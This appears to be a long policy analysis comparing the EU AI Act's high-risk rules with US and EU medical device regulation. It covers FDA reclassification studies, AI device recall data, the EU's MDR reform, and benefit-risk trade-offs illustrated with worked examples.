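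The high-risk duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start therefore lets more systems avoid the duties permanently, as Soares (2026) warned before the vote in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. For example, a bank could install a loan assessor in November 2027 and keep using it for years without meeting the new requirements.

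Many systems may lose this exemption fairly soon. Models improve so quickly that few banks will want to use a 2027 model in 2032, and replacing it could well count as a significant change. But the rule also gives a bank a reason to put off an upgrade that would make its decisions more accurate. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

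## How are medical devices sorted, and what happened when classes changed?

The AI Act's risk classes are still untested, but the United States has sorted medical devices by risk since 1976. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since moved hundreds of kinds of device to a lower class, so economists can compare them with similar devices whose class did not change.

### The American classes

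The FDA classifies types of device, not individual products. For example, daily-wear soft contact lenses are one type and extended-wear lenses are another. There are more than 5,000 types. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) reports that about 41% of them are in class I, 56% in class II and 2% in class III.

Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors. Roughly nine in ten Class I device types are exempt from review, so their manufacturers can start selling them after registering with the FDA.

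Class II is for moderate risks. The usual route to market is *510(k) clearance*, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Few manufacturers have to run a trial on patients.

Class III is for high-risk devices and for those the FDA knows too little about. These devices generally need *premarket approval*, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

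In a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, cited by Rogers, FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for one that needed premarket approval.

Clearance is cheaper because the FDA relies on what it already knows about the predicate, but it may not know much. The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and small differences can add up along the chain. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a device its maker has voluntarily recalled can serve as a predicate.

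A device unlike anything on the market has no predicate, so it falls into class III automatically, however harmless it is. Since 1997 manufacturers have been able to request a lower class through the *De Novo* route. Until Congress changed the law in 2012, they first had to apply for a 510(k) clearance that they knew they wouldn't get. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Facilitating Medical Device Innovation*, the FDA received only 119 De Novo petitions between 1998 and 2009. A successful De Novo application also creates a new device type that competitors can use as a predicate, so the first company pays for evidence that benefits them too.

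How much a buyer gains from a device does not affect its class. An ultrasound scanner is in the same class whether a private hospital uses it on 50 patients a day or a village clinic uses it on two.

### The European classes and Rule 11

The European Union sorts medical devices into four classes. Stethoscopes are in class I, hearing aids in IIa, ventilators in IIb and pacemakers in III. Manufacturers of most class I devices check their own products. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The assessment is more thorough for higher classes.

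Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation classifies software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

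That leaves very little in class I, so even the maker of a simple medical app usually has to pay a notified body. In December 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the rule, but according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, the changes are modest and would leave almost all medical device software in class IIa or higher.

### How one program can belong in several classes

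Rule 11 classifies software mainly by how much damage a decision based on it could do. Regulators can also consider how much weight the doctor gives to the software. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national regulators work out common approaches, published a framework in 2014 that uses both factors to sort software into four categories, from I (lowest risk) to IV (highest).

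A program that analyses heart and lung sounds from a digital stethoscope *diagnoses* if staff act on its result straight away. It *drives* care if it helps them decide what to do next, for example which child a specialist should see first. It *informs* if it adds background that won't lead to immediate action, such as a chart of earlier recordings. The condition can be critical (such as a heart defect in a newborn), serious (moderate asthma) or non-serious (a cold).

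EU guidance on Rule 11 matches each combination with a European class, which the table gives in brackets.

| Condition | Diagnoses or treats | Drives care | Informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (III) | III (IIb) | II (IIa) |
| Serious | III (IIb) | II (IIa) | I (IIa) |
| Non-serious | II (IIa) | I (IIa) | I (IIa) |

The same code can therefore be in any of the four international categories. European rules make fewer distinctions and put six of the nine combinations in class IIa, so a program that displays background information about colds needs review by a notified body, as does one that sorts asthma patients by urgency.

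It is hard to predict how much weight users will give a program's output. A manufacturer may declare that its program only informs, but an officer with 40 people in the waiting room may simply do what it suggests.

A tool like the one in the Kenyan clinics is also hard to classify because it comments on every kind of visit. If its alerts drive care, it would fall in class IIa for colds and IIb for heart defects, and European law applies the strictest class to the whole product. The provider could get a lower class by excluding critical conditions, but alerts may be most valuable for those conditions. American law might not treat the tool as a device, because a 2016 statute exempts some software that supports health professionals, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves.

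### Comparing devices that changed class

Patents for contact lenses may rise after the FDA moves them to a lower class for reasons unrelated to the move, since patents for other devices may have risen too. Rogers therefore subtracts the change in patents for comparison device types that kept their class, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If yearly patents rise from 8 to 24 for a reclassified type and from 8 to 12 for the comparison types, the estimated effect is 12 patents a year, which is the rise of 16 minus the 4 that would probably have come anyway.

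The comparison works only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Rogers finds that they had followed similar trends beforehand. She also repeats the analysis with three comparison groups: device types with similar earlier figures, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA reclassified only later. Extended-wear contact lenses, for example, are in the second group because they stayed in class III when daily-wear lenses moved to class II.

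The study covers 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including spinal fusion devices, and a larger number that it moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing. The table shows Rogers's preferred estimates, which use the comparison types with the most similar earlier figures. "Unclear" means that the change is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

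| Per device type and year | III to II: before | III to II: change | II to I: before | II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (unclear) |
| New firms with patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 1.0 | +3.0 | no data | no data |
| Price of related procedures | $1,653 | +6% (unclear) | $147 | −27% |
| Reports of hospitalisation | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
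| Reports of life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.7 (unclear) | 0.07 | −0.7 (unclear) |
| Reports of death | 0.08 | +0.9 (unclear) | 0.21 | −0.4 (unclear) |

### From class III to class II

Cheaper approval brought many more products. Patents more than doubled and submissions to the FDA quadrupled. Each device type used to attract a company submitting its first device of any kind about once every 14 years, and afterwards about once every two years. Later patents cited the new patents about three times as often as they cited the earlier ones, so the extra patents were probably not just trivial variations.

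Companies with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. This fits the fixed-cost argument, since a newcomer has to learn the procedures while a large manufacturer already has a department for them. Prices hardly changed, but Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to procedures in the insurance data.

The safety results are less reassuring than Rogers's abstract, which says that severe adverse events "do not increase". In the preferred comparison, hospitalisation reports rose by about three a year for device types that had previously averaged one every four years, and the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two comparison groups give almost the same increase, 3.1 and 2.9 a year. Their margins of error are wider, so neither is statistically significant on its own, but three such similar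 estimates are weak grounds for concluding that severe events did not increase.

More reports don't have to mean more dangerous devices, though, because the FDA's database counts total reports, not reports per patient. If a device type would have had one report a year without the change, and the lower class quadrupled its use, it would have four reports a year, an increase of three, even if each device was as safe as before. Rogers adjusts for use elsewhere in the study but had too few linked device types to do so here. The number of reports probably rose, but it is unknown whether the risk to each patient did.

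### From class II to class I

When the FDA moved device types from class II to class I, innovation increased less. Patents rose by about 60%, but the increase is statistically significant only when measured against the other two comparison groups. More new firms filed patents, and the price of related procedures fell. Rogers reports a 32% fall, but the estimate is a drop of 0.32 in the logarithm of the price, or about 27%. The fall was about 13% when human experts, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures.

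The most surprising result is that deregulation appeared to reduce harm. Hospitalisation reports increased much more for the comparison device types than for the deregulated ones, giving an estimated reduction of 1.8 reports a year. This can exceed the deregulated types' starting average of 0.14 a year because the reduction is relative to what would otherwise have happened. Rogers puts it at 61–71% of that level.

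The database may explain part of this. Commenting on an earlier version of the study, Fiedler noted in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* that manufacturers' reports entered the database only in 1996, when the FDA was also moving many device types to class I. Two types with equally few reports before 1996 might have differed greatly once manufacturers' reports were included, whatever their class. Similar trends beforehand are therefore weak evidence that the two groups would have stayed similar. Fiedler suggested using only the kinds of report that the database had collected throughout.

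The December 2025 version includes a check of this kind. Serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell. Starting about seven years after the change, the deregulated types had roughly half as many product recalls as the comparison types. Rogers accepts that the expanded database probably contributed to the large initial drop. The deregulated types may well have become safer, but the size of the improvement is doubtful.

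Fiedler also questioned how far the results apply to other devices. The types that moved from class III to class II were very different from the rest of class III, so moving a typical class III device could have different effects. For moves from class II to class I, Fiedler asked why the FDA had put the reclassified types and their supposed matches in different classes in the first place.

In 1996 the FDA picked candidates for class I by scoring device types on the injuries they had caused, how much people used them, and their health benefit and effectiveness. More injuries raised a type's score, greater benefit lowered it, and types with low scores became candidates. Types that helped patients more were thus somewhat more likely to get the lighter rules, but the FDA did not consider what hospitals or manufacturers earned.

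### Can lawsuits replace review?

Rogers attributes the apparent fall in harm mainly to liability, the duty to pay for damage. In the early 1990s, a manufacturer with a 510(k) clearance could often defeat a lawsuit by arguing that it had complied with federal rules. A manufacturer whose device moved to class I had no clearance, so it lost this defence. It could expect to pay more for injuries, which gave it a reason to prevent them. A move from class III to class II left the defence in place and did not create this incentive.

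Two findings support this explanation. Safety improved most at companies with large assets, which have the most to lose in court. And serious events and recalls didn't change significantly after the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I in 2015, when most of their makers had already lost the defence. The 2015 result also suggests that the FDA can sometimes drop a review of low-risk products without making them measurably more dangerous.

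The timing makes it harder to attribute the difference between the two groups to liability. The Supreme Court weakened the defence for class II devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996, the year of the first large move to class I, so manufacturers that stayed in class II also became easier to sue.

Liability also fails when a company can't pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a device has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, and a better alarm would halve that chance for $200,000 a year. The alarm prevents $250,000 of expected damage a year, so it is worth having, and a company that could pay the full $50 million would buy it. A company with assets of $5 million can lose only those assets, so the alarm saves it an expected $25,000 a year and it won't buy one. Rogers suggests that small companies should have to carry insurance. If the insurer charged $250,000 a year less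 to a company with the alarm, the small company would buy the alarm too.

Even a rich company has little reason to fear lawsuits if victims don't know who harmed them. A patient will know if a spinal implant breaks, but an applicant may not know that a bank's model wrongly refused them. Liability is also weaker where courts award smaller damages. Rogers notes that class actions and punitive damages make American manufacturers unusually exposed to liability, so the same deregulation could reduce safety in a country that caps damages.

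### When a test is worth the wait

Lawsuits also do little to prevent a fault that nobody knows about. Rogers finds that older device types fared better after a move to a lower class, presumably because manufacturers and regulators had learned how they fail. After a move from class III to II, reported events tended to become more severe for types that had been around for less than about 30 years, and less severe for older ones. For moves from class II to I, the dividing age was about 63 years. These ages come from a straight line fitted to widely scattered results, so a regulator shouldn't treat them as precise limits.

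Evidence supports testing new high-risk devices. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared the US and EU markets for coronary stents, small tubes that keep arteries open. Europe required less evidence at the time, so doctors there got new stents sooner but knew less about them. Grennan and Town estimated that the American requirements were close to the level with the greatest total benefit, and that Europe would have gained from more testing.

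An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. A new device could treat 10,000 patients a year for five years. Compared with the old treatment, each patient gains $1,000 if the device is good and loses $2,000 if it is bad. A trial would take the first year, cost $10 million and show whether the device is good or bad.

| Chance that the device is bad | Net benefit without a trial | Net benefit with a trial |
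|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42.5 million | $28 million |
| 18% | $23 million | $23 million |
| 30% | $5 million | $18 million |

The trial is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad device is above about 18%. That is more likely for a new kind of implant than for the twentieth version of a familiar one, which is the best argument for reducing review as a type matures. The calculation assumes that doctors never notice a bad device on their own. If they notice after two years and stop using it, the break-even chance rises to 40%. Good monitoring after sale can therefore replace some testing before sale, if the harm shows up quickly and doctors can stop using the device.

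### How many AI devices have companies recalled?

The FDA's list of AI devices begins in 1995, but most of the products on it are much newer. Researchers haven't been able to study what happens when AI devices change class, so they have mostly counted recalls.

Windecker and colleagues examined the 903 AI devices on the list by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, typically a little over a year after the FDA authorised them. Of the 903 devices, 877 had 510(k) clearance, 22 went through De Novo and only two had premarket approval. According to the FDA's public documents, 505 devices had a clinical performance study and 218 had none. The documents don't include this information for the other 180. Only 12 of the reported studies were randomised trials.

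All but one of the recalled devices had 510(k) clearance, but so did 97% of all devices on the list. The recall rate among cleared devices was the same 4.8% as for the whole list. Only two devices had premarket approval, which is too few for a comparison, so these figures can't show whether the easier route is more dangerous.

The lack of clinical studies may matter more. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance.

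*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up on the original 903 devices that supports a weaker conclusion. The raw difference is still large, with companies recalling 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But the gap narrowed once the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. They estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no study and a 3.7% chance if it had one, and the margins of error overlap widely. Where the documents didn't mention whether a study existed, the rate of recall was 1.39 times as high as with a study, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference.

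Whether the product included hardware made a bigger difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Some of these recalls may have had little to do with AI. Ren and colleagues also found that the most frequently reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them. A test of the software alone could miss such problems.

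### Why recall counts measure safety poorly

The fact that 95% of AI devices haven't been recalled doesn't show that they are safe. Manufacturers start most recalls voluntarily, and Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) note in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that doing so often takes them a long time. A company that monitors its software closely after selling it will find more faults and look worse than one that never checks and so may have nothing to recall.

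How much a device is used also affects its chance of being recalled. Suppose one program misreads one scan in 10,000 and hospitals use it on five million scans a year, while another misreads one in 100 and they use it on 5,000. The first makes 500 mistakes a year and the second makes 50, so the first is more likely to attract complaints and a recall, even though its error rate is 100 times lower. This might partly explain why, in the data from Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

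A recall can also be minor, because the term covers corrections as well as removals. A company may fix a fault or change a label and leave the product in use. Software makers can sometimes fix a fault in an ordinary update, which Lee and colleagues couldn't count unless someone had labelled it a recall.

Even the causes of recalls are uncertain, because information about them comes mainly from the manufacturer's own investigation. Chen and colleagues attribute 42% of 162 AI device recalls to software design, but manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. A better measure of safety would compare the number of patients harmed per 1,000 uses with the harm to similar patients whose doctors didn't have the device. That requires studies like the Kenyan trial, which hardly any AI devices have had.

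### Europe's extended deadlines

The FDA moved devices into lower classes, while the EU's Medical Device Regulation moved many into higher ones. The regulation applied from May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. Manufacturers needed new certificates even for products that hospitals had used for years, and much software that had been in class I needed review by a notified body for the first time.

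Old certificates were supposed to expire by May 2024. In 2023 lawmakers extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for class III and most implantable class IIb devices, and to the end of 2028 for most others. They also removed the deadline for selling old stock (Citeline, *Proposal To Amend MDR/IVDR May Pass ‘Final Step’ Before Adoption Next Week*). A later amendment also gave some diagnostic tests more time and required companies to warn of supply interruptions (Citeline, *MDR/IVDR Amending Document Finally Adopted*).

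Some devices can therefore stay on sale without meeting all of the stricter rules until more than 11 years after the EU adopted them. The extension applies only if the manufacturer doesn't significantly change the device's design or purpose, so it discourages improvements, as the AI Act's exemption for older systems does.

Without the extra time, patients might have lost devices they needed. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report, describes shortages and withdrawals of critical devices after the regulation took effect, but gives no figures for either. A count of withdrawals would be hard to interpret anyway. Some manufacturers drop a product because it is obsolete or because they can't show that it is safe, and the rule is meant to remove products in the second group.

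Withdrawals are a concern when the product is safe but has few buyers. Suppose a certificate lasts five years and costs €100,000, or €20,000 a year. A company that sells 100 catheters for newborns each year at a profit of €150 each earns €15,000 before paying for the certificate, so it will stop selling them. Each catheter might be worth thousands of euros to the child, but the company keeps only €150 of that. A company that sells 10,000 ordinary catheters a year at the same profit would earn back the €100,000 within a month.

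### The reform of the device rules

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the regulation. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) reports that an evaluation had found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. According to *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (EU Reporter, 2025), the Commission expects savings of €3.3 billion a year, about 2% of a European market it values at roughly €170 billion.

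According to Trevino's summary of the debate in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the best-known changes would move certain devices to a lower class and end the fixed five-year cycle of recertification. Certificates without an expiry date would help the maker of the newborns' catheter. If the €100,000 certificate lasted ten years instead of five, it would cost €10,000 a year and the product would be profitable again, unless interim inspections used up the saving.

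The proposal would also create a category of "well-established technology", with requirements proportionate to its lower risk, and special routes for breakthrough devices and devices for rare conditions. The new category resembles Rogers's advice to ease review as a type of device matures. But in the American study, harm decreased mainly where manufacturers faced costly lawsuits. European manufacturers generally face less legal risk, so the EU would have to rely more on monitoring devices after sale. National governments welcomed most of the proposal, but the Council reported that several were wary of the combined effect of so many simplifications. The Commission hadn't carried out a full impact assessment, arguing that the law's main features would stay the same.

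The proposal would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, so manufacturers would mainly have to follow one set of rules. Several governments support this, though some want more detailed AI requirements in the device rules.

The reform isn't law yet. The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. On December 8, the national governments agreed on their own position, and they will have to negotiate a common text with Parliament.

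Industry and testing organisations want different things from those negotiations. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, backs open-ended certificates and less duplication. Pharma Deutschland complains in *MDR-Reform* that the governments' version still requires recertification. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would leave gaps in safety. Its members have an interest in keeping such checks because they earn money from them, but manufacturers have just as much interest in avoiding them.

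TÜV-Verband suggests another way to cut costs, by giving fewer checks and lower fees to manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. This would work against the ratchet effect, since a firm would gain by revealing a cheap way to be safe instead of hiding it. But the regulator would need a good measure of safety, because rewarding companies for having few recalls would give them a reason not to look for faults.

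## Should a larger benefit ever justify a lower standard?

When the FDA decides whether to approve a particular medical device, American law requires it to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness, although the device's class doesn't depend on how much anyone gains from it. A regulator makes a *benefit-risk judgement* in a product's favour when it concludes that the expected benefits outweigh the remaining risks.

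### How the FDA weighs benefit against risk

The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains how reviewers judge devices that need premarket approval or take the De Novo route. They consider the size, likelihood and duration of both the benefits and the harms. They also consider how reliable the evidence is, what risks patients would accept and whether another treatment exists. If none does, even a very small and uncertain benefit can be enough, as long as it probably outweighs the risk.

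Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with a heart condition die within a year, and a new implant reduces that to 10, including 3 who die from the operation. The FDA might well approve it. If doctors already had an implant that reduced deaths to 8, with only 1 from the operation, the new one would be hard to justify, although it would be as safe as before. In medicine, a larger benefit can justify lower safety, even though every manufacturer has to pass the same test.

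The FDA counts only some benefits, such as longer survival, relief from symptoms and, for diagnostic tests, stopping a disease from spreading. Its factors don't include the manufacturer's revenue or the hospital's savings. The benefit must also be supported by valid scientific evidence, so theoretical benefits don't count.

### Devices for small groups of patients

Since 1990 Congress has allowed weaker evidence for devices that treat or diagnose rare conditions. This *humanitarian device exemption* covers conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people in the United States per year, according to the FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption*. The limit was about 4,000 until Congress raised it in 2016.

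The manufacturer doesn't have to prove that such a device is effective. According to the FDA's *Getting a Humanitarian Use Device to Market*, the manufacturer must show that the device won't expose patients to an unreasonable or significant risk, and that the probable benefit outweighs the risk. No comparable device can be on the market, apart from others with the same exemption.

The exemption exists mainly because trials are hard to run with so few patients. They are also expensive per patient. If a device sells for ten years, a $20 million trial adds $10 per patient when 200,000 people use the device each year, but $1,000 when 2,000 do.

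In return, manufacturers and hospitals accept restrictions. Hospitals may use the device only under an ethics committee's oversight, and the label must state that nobody has demonstrated its effectiveness. The manufacturer may profit only if the device is for children, if children don't get the condition it addresses, or if a children's version isn't feasible. Even then, the manufacturer must stop profiting once it has sold enough devices in a year for 8,000 patients.

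A regulator that accepts weaker evidence can still require some. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017) examined the 28 exemptions that the FDA approved from 2007 to 2015 and found that most applications included at least one prospective clinical trial.

The Wingspan stent, a tube that holds open narrowed arteries in the brain, is a less reassuring case. The FDA approved it under this exemption in 2005 for patients whose disease had resisted treatment. According to *Enhanced external counter pulsation therapy*, 14.7% of patients given stents in a later trial had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those given intensive medical treatment, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

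In 2012 the FDA restricted the Wingspan stent to a much smaller group of patients (FDA, *Narrowed Indications for Use for the Stryker Wingspan Stent System*). Among other conditions, they must have had at least two strokes despite aggressive medical treatment. The FDA kept the stent available to them because they were at serious risk of a fatal stroke and had few alternatives.

A follow-up study that the FDA ordered found a 2.6% rate of stroke or death among patients who met the new conditions and 23.9% among those who didn't, according to Medical Device Network. The two groups differed in health, so the new conditions may not explain the whole gap. The study also didn't compare the stent with medical treatment alone, so it can't show that the stent helps even the patients who met the conditions. Still, the FDA had let doctors use the stent for seven years on a wider group, many of whom probably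 faced unacceptable risks.

### Faster review for breakthrough devices

The FDA's breakthrough programme is for devices that offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. They must also meet one of four criteria, such as having no approved alternative. By June 30, 2026, the agency had accepted 1,320 devices into the programme and authorised 210 for sale, according to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*.

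Breakthrough devices must officially meet the usual standards, and they mainly gain speed. *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices* (Gupte, Nitave and Gobburu, 2025) reports that premarket approval took an average of 230 days for breakthrough devices and 399 days for others, while 510(k) clearance took practically the same time for both. But the FDA can also accept more uncertainty at approval and have the manufacturer collect some of the evidence afterwards.

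Such evidence can take a long time to arrive. *Medical Devices Applying for Outpatient Medicare Supplemental Payments* examined devices, including some breakthrough devices, that qualified for extra payments from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Manufacturers had to carry out ten studies after approval and had completed five by September 2024, typically after three years.

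Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) reports that by mid-2025, 17 of the 160 authorised breakthrough devices had been recalled, one of them in the most serious category. Gupte and colleagues counted only eight recalls among 128 devices. Neither source compares these devices with similar ones that went through ordinary review, so the counts don't show whether the programme lets in more dangerous products.

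Walter Johnson, who wrote the Stanford piece, also argues that manufacturers shouldn't get both expedited review and protection from lawsuits. Federal law blocks many lawsuits over devices with premarket approval, apparently even if the FDA sped up its review. Patients then bear some of the risk of faster innovation and may have no claim against the company if a device fails.

### Emergency authorisation

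In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a product if the disease is serious or life-threatening and there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. It must also be reasonable to believe that the product *may* be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. Ordinarily, the manufacturer would have to provide reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective.

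COVID-19 testing in the US showed the dangers of both strictness and leniency. According to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, many laboratories couldn't use the government's first test for weeks, when the FDA had authorised no other. The FDA then relaxed its requirements. It authorised more than 100 tests in the first five months of the pandemic and let companies sell some others without prior review.

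Poor tests reached the market as a result. By February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 companies on an import alert, according to Medical Device Network. The inspector general said that nobody knew how many of the poor tests people had used or how they had affected public health, according to MedTech Dive. The tests may also have harmed people who never took one, since anyone who wrongly believed they were immune could have infected others.

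Deciding when to end an emergency exception is also difficult. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, recommended that the FDA develop a policy on when to start and stop allowing unauthorised tests. The FDA published a draft in May 2024, but the recommendation was still open in February 2025.

### Where benefit counts in the EU AI Act

Article 7 of the AI Act governs changes to the list of high-risk uses. Before adding a use, the European Commission must decide whether it is at least as risky as those already listed, based on eleven criteria in Article 7(2). Most of the criteria concern harm, such as how many people a system could affect and whether they can opt out, but one is the "magnitude and likelihood of benefit". The amended text, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines this as benefit "for individuals, groups, or society at large".

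Under Article 7, the Commission decides about whole categories of use, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and has no procedure for exempting one bank. A bank would therefore gain little by arguing that its shareholders are a group. A large benefit isn't enough to remove a use from the list either. The use must no longer pose any significant risk, and its removal must not reduce the overall level of protection.

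Article 46 lets a national authority allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is complete. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, human life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. A power company might qualify if it needed a system to prevent a blackout, but a bank that wanted to process loans more cheaply would not.

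Even the power company would have to meet the safety requirements. The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system complies with them, and only for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system before they have permission, but if permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results.

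The article doesn't apply to the clinic's diagnosis checker, because AI in medical devices qualifies only for the exceptions in device law. Most other providers would gain little from it, since they do their own conformity assessments and don't have to wait for an outside body.

Lawmakers considered the purposes of AI systems when they wrote the Act. Gasiola and colleagues describe this as balancing people's fundamental rights against legitimate purposes, including the freedom to run a business. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't use that exception merely to find out which employees are unhappy in their jobs, however much it would gain from knowing.

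### Who gains and who bears the risk

Device law can rely on benefit partly because the same person usually gets the benefit and bears the risk. With AI, the benefit and the risk often fall on different people.

| Use | Who gains most | Who suffers from mistakes | Can that person refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain stent | Patient | Patient | Usually |
| Clinic's diagnosis checker | Patients | Patients | Perhaps, if there is another clinic |
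| Bank's loan assessor | Bank | Applicants | Only by giving up the loan |
| Screening of job applicants | Employer | Applicants | Only by giving up the job |
| Face recognition by police | Police and the public | People it misidentifies | No |

Consent is imperfect in medicine too. An infant can't give it, and the early Wingspan patients couldn't have known about risks that researchers hadn't yet measured. But those patients at least took the risk for the sake of their own health.

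Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether one person's gain can justify another person's loss. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor argued that a policy increases total wealth if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. His example was the repeal of Britain's tariffs on grain, which made food cheaper but cost landowners money. Kaldor thought that whether to actually compensate the landowners was a political question that economics couldn't answer. Calculations that add up everybody's gains and losses, like the ones used earlier to find the best safety level, rely on his argument.

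In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that when people's basic rights are at stake, a larger total gain for many cannot make it just to impose sacrifices on a few. A lawmaker who takes this view would want everyone to have the same basic protection, however much others could gain by weakening it.

The US Supreme Court took a similar position in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average and so cost the fund more. The Court ruled this illegal because the law protected each woman as an individual, and the extra cost of treating her equally was no defence. Employers have more defences available when they treat everyone alike but one group does worse. They can justify a selection test, for example, by showing that the job requires it.

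### An employer that wants to save money

Suppose a company receives 10,000 job applications a year. Its recruiters cost $200,000 and wrongly reject 300 applicants. An AI system would cost $10,000 and wrongly reject 400. Further checks would cost $60,000 and reduce the number of wrong rejections to 320. A wrongly rejected applicant loses $1,500 on average.

| Compared with recruiters | Company saves | Applicants lose | Net gain |
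|---|---|---|---|
| AI without checks | $190,000 | $150,000 | $40,000 |
| AI with checks | $130,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |

The relevant comparison is between the same system with and without the checks. It produces a net gain either way, but the gain is larger with the checks. Kaldor's test therefore doesn't support a lower standard here, even though the company would rather skip the checks and the test gives its savings full weight.

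The two views conflict if the checks are more expensive. If they cost $150,000, the net gain with checks would be only $10,000, so a lawmaker who wanted the largest total would let the company skip them. The company could in theory pay $1,500 to each of the 100 additional people it wrongly rejected and still be $40,000 better off, but neither the company nor the applicants would know who had been wrongly rejected, so nobody would get the money.

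Adding up gains and losses can also hide the harm. If a hiring system rejects one applicant and an equally good one gets the job, the second person's gain roughly cancels the first's loss, and the total hardly changes. That would be true even if the system always rejected people whose CVs had a gap caused by illness. This is a good reason not to rely on totals alone in hiring, where unfairness is largely about who gets the job.

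Equal protection rules out exposing applicants to more mistakes merely because the employer saves money. It can't mean that nobody is ever wrongly rejected, because recruiters make mistakes too, and it doesn't determine how strict the standard should be. If the AI system wrongly rejected only 200 people and no group did worse than before, applicants would be better protected, and the employer's savings would be no reason to object.

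### An understaffed clinic

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 visits a year, 1,000 of them by infants. It can afford a lightly tested AI tool but not a fully tested one. The table shows how many serious mistakes would occur each year.

| | Infants | Other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Lightly tested tool for everyone | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Lightly tested tool, except for infants | 40 | 90 | 130 |
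| Fully tested tool for everyone | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Requiring full testing would leave the clinic without a tool, and 200 patients would suffer serious mistakes instead of 140. The lightly tested tool would still harm some people whom the officers alone would have treated correctly. But nobody knows in advance who they will be, and older patients would have good reason to accept the tool because their risk falls from 1.8% to 1.0% per visit. The job applicants in the previous example faced a higher risk so that somebody else could save money.

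Infants, however, would be worse off, because their risk would rise from 4% to 5%. The clinic should therefore not use the tool for them, and excluding them also reduces total mistakes. The FDA similarly restricted the Wingspan stent to patients who seemed likely to benefit.

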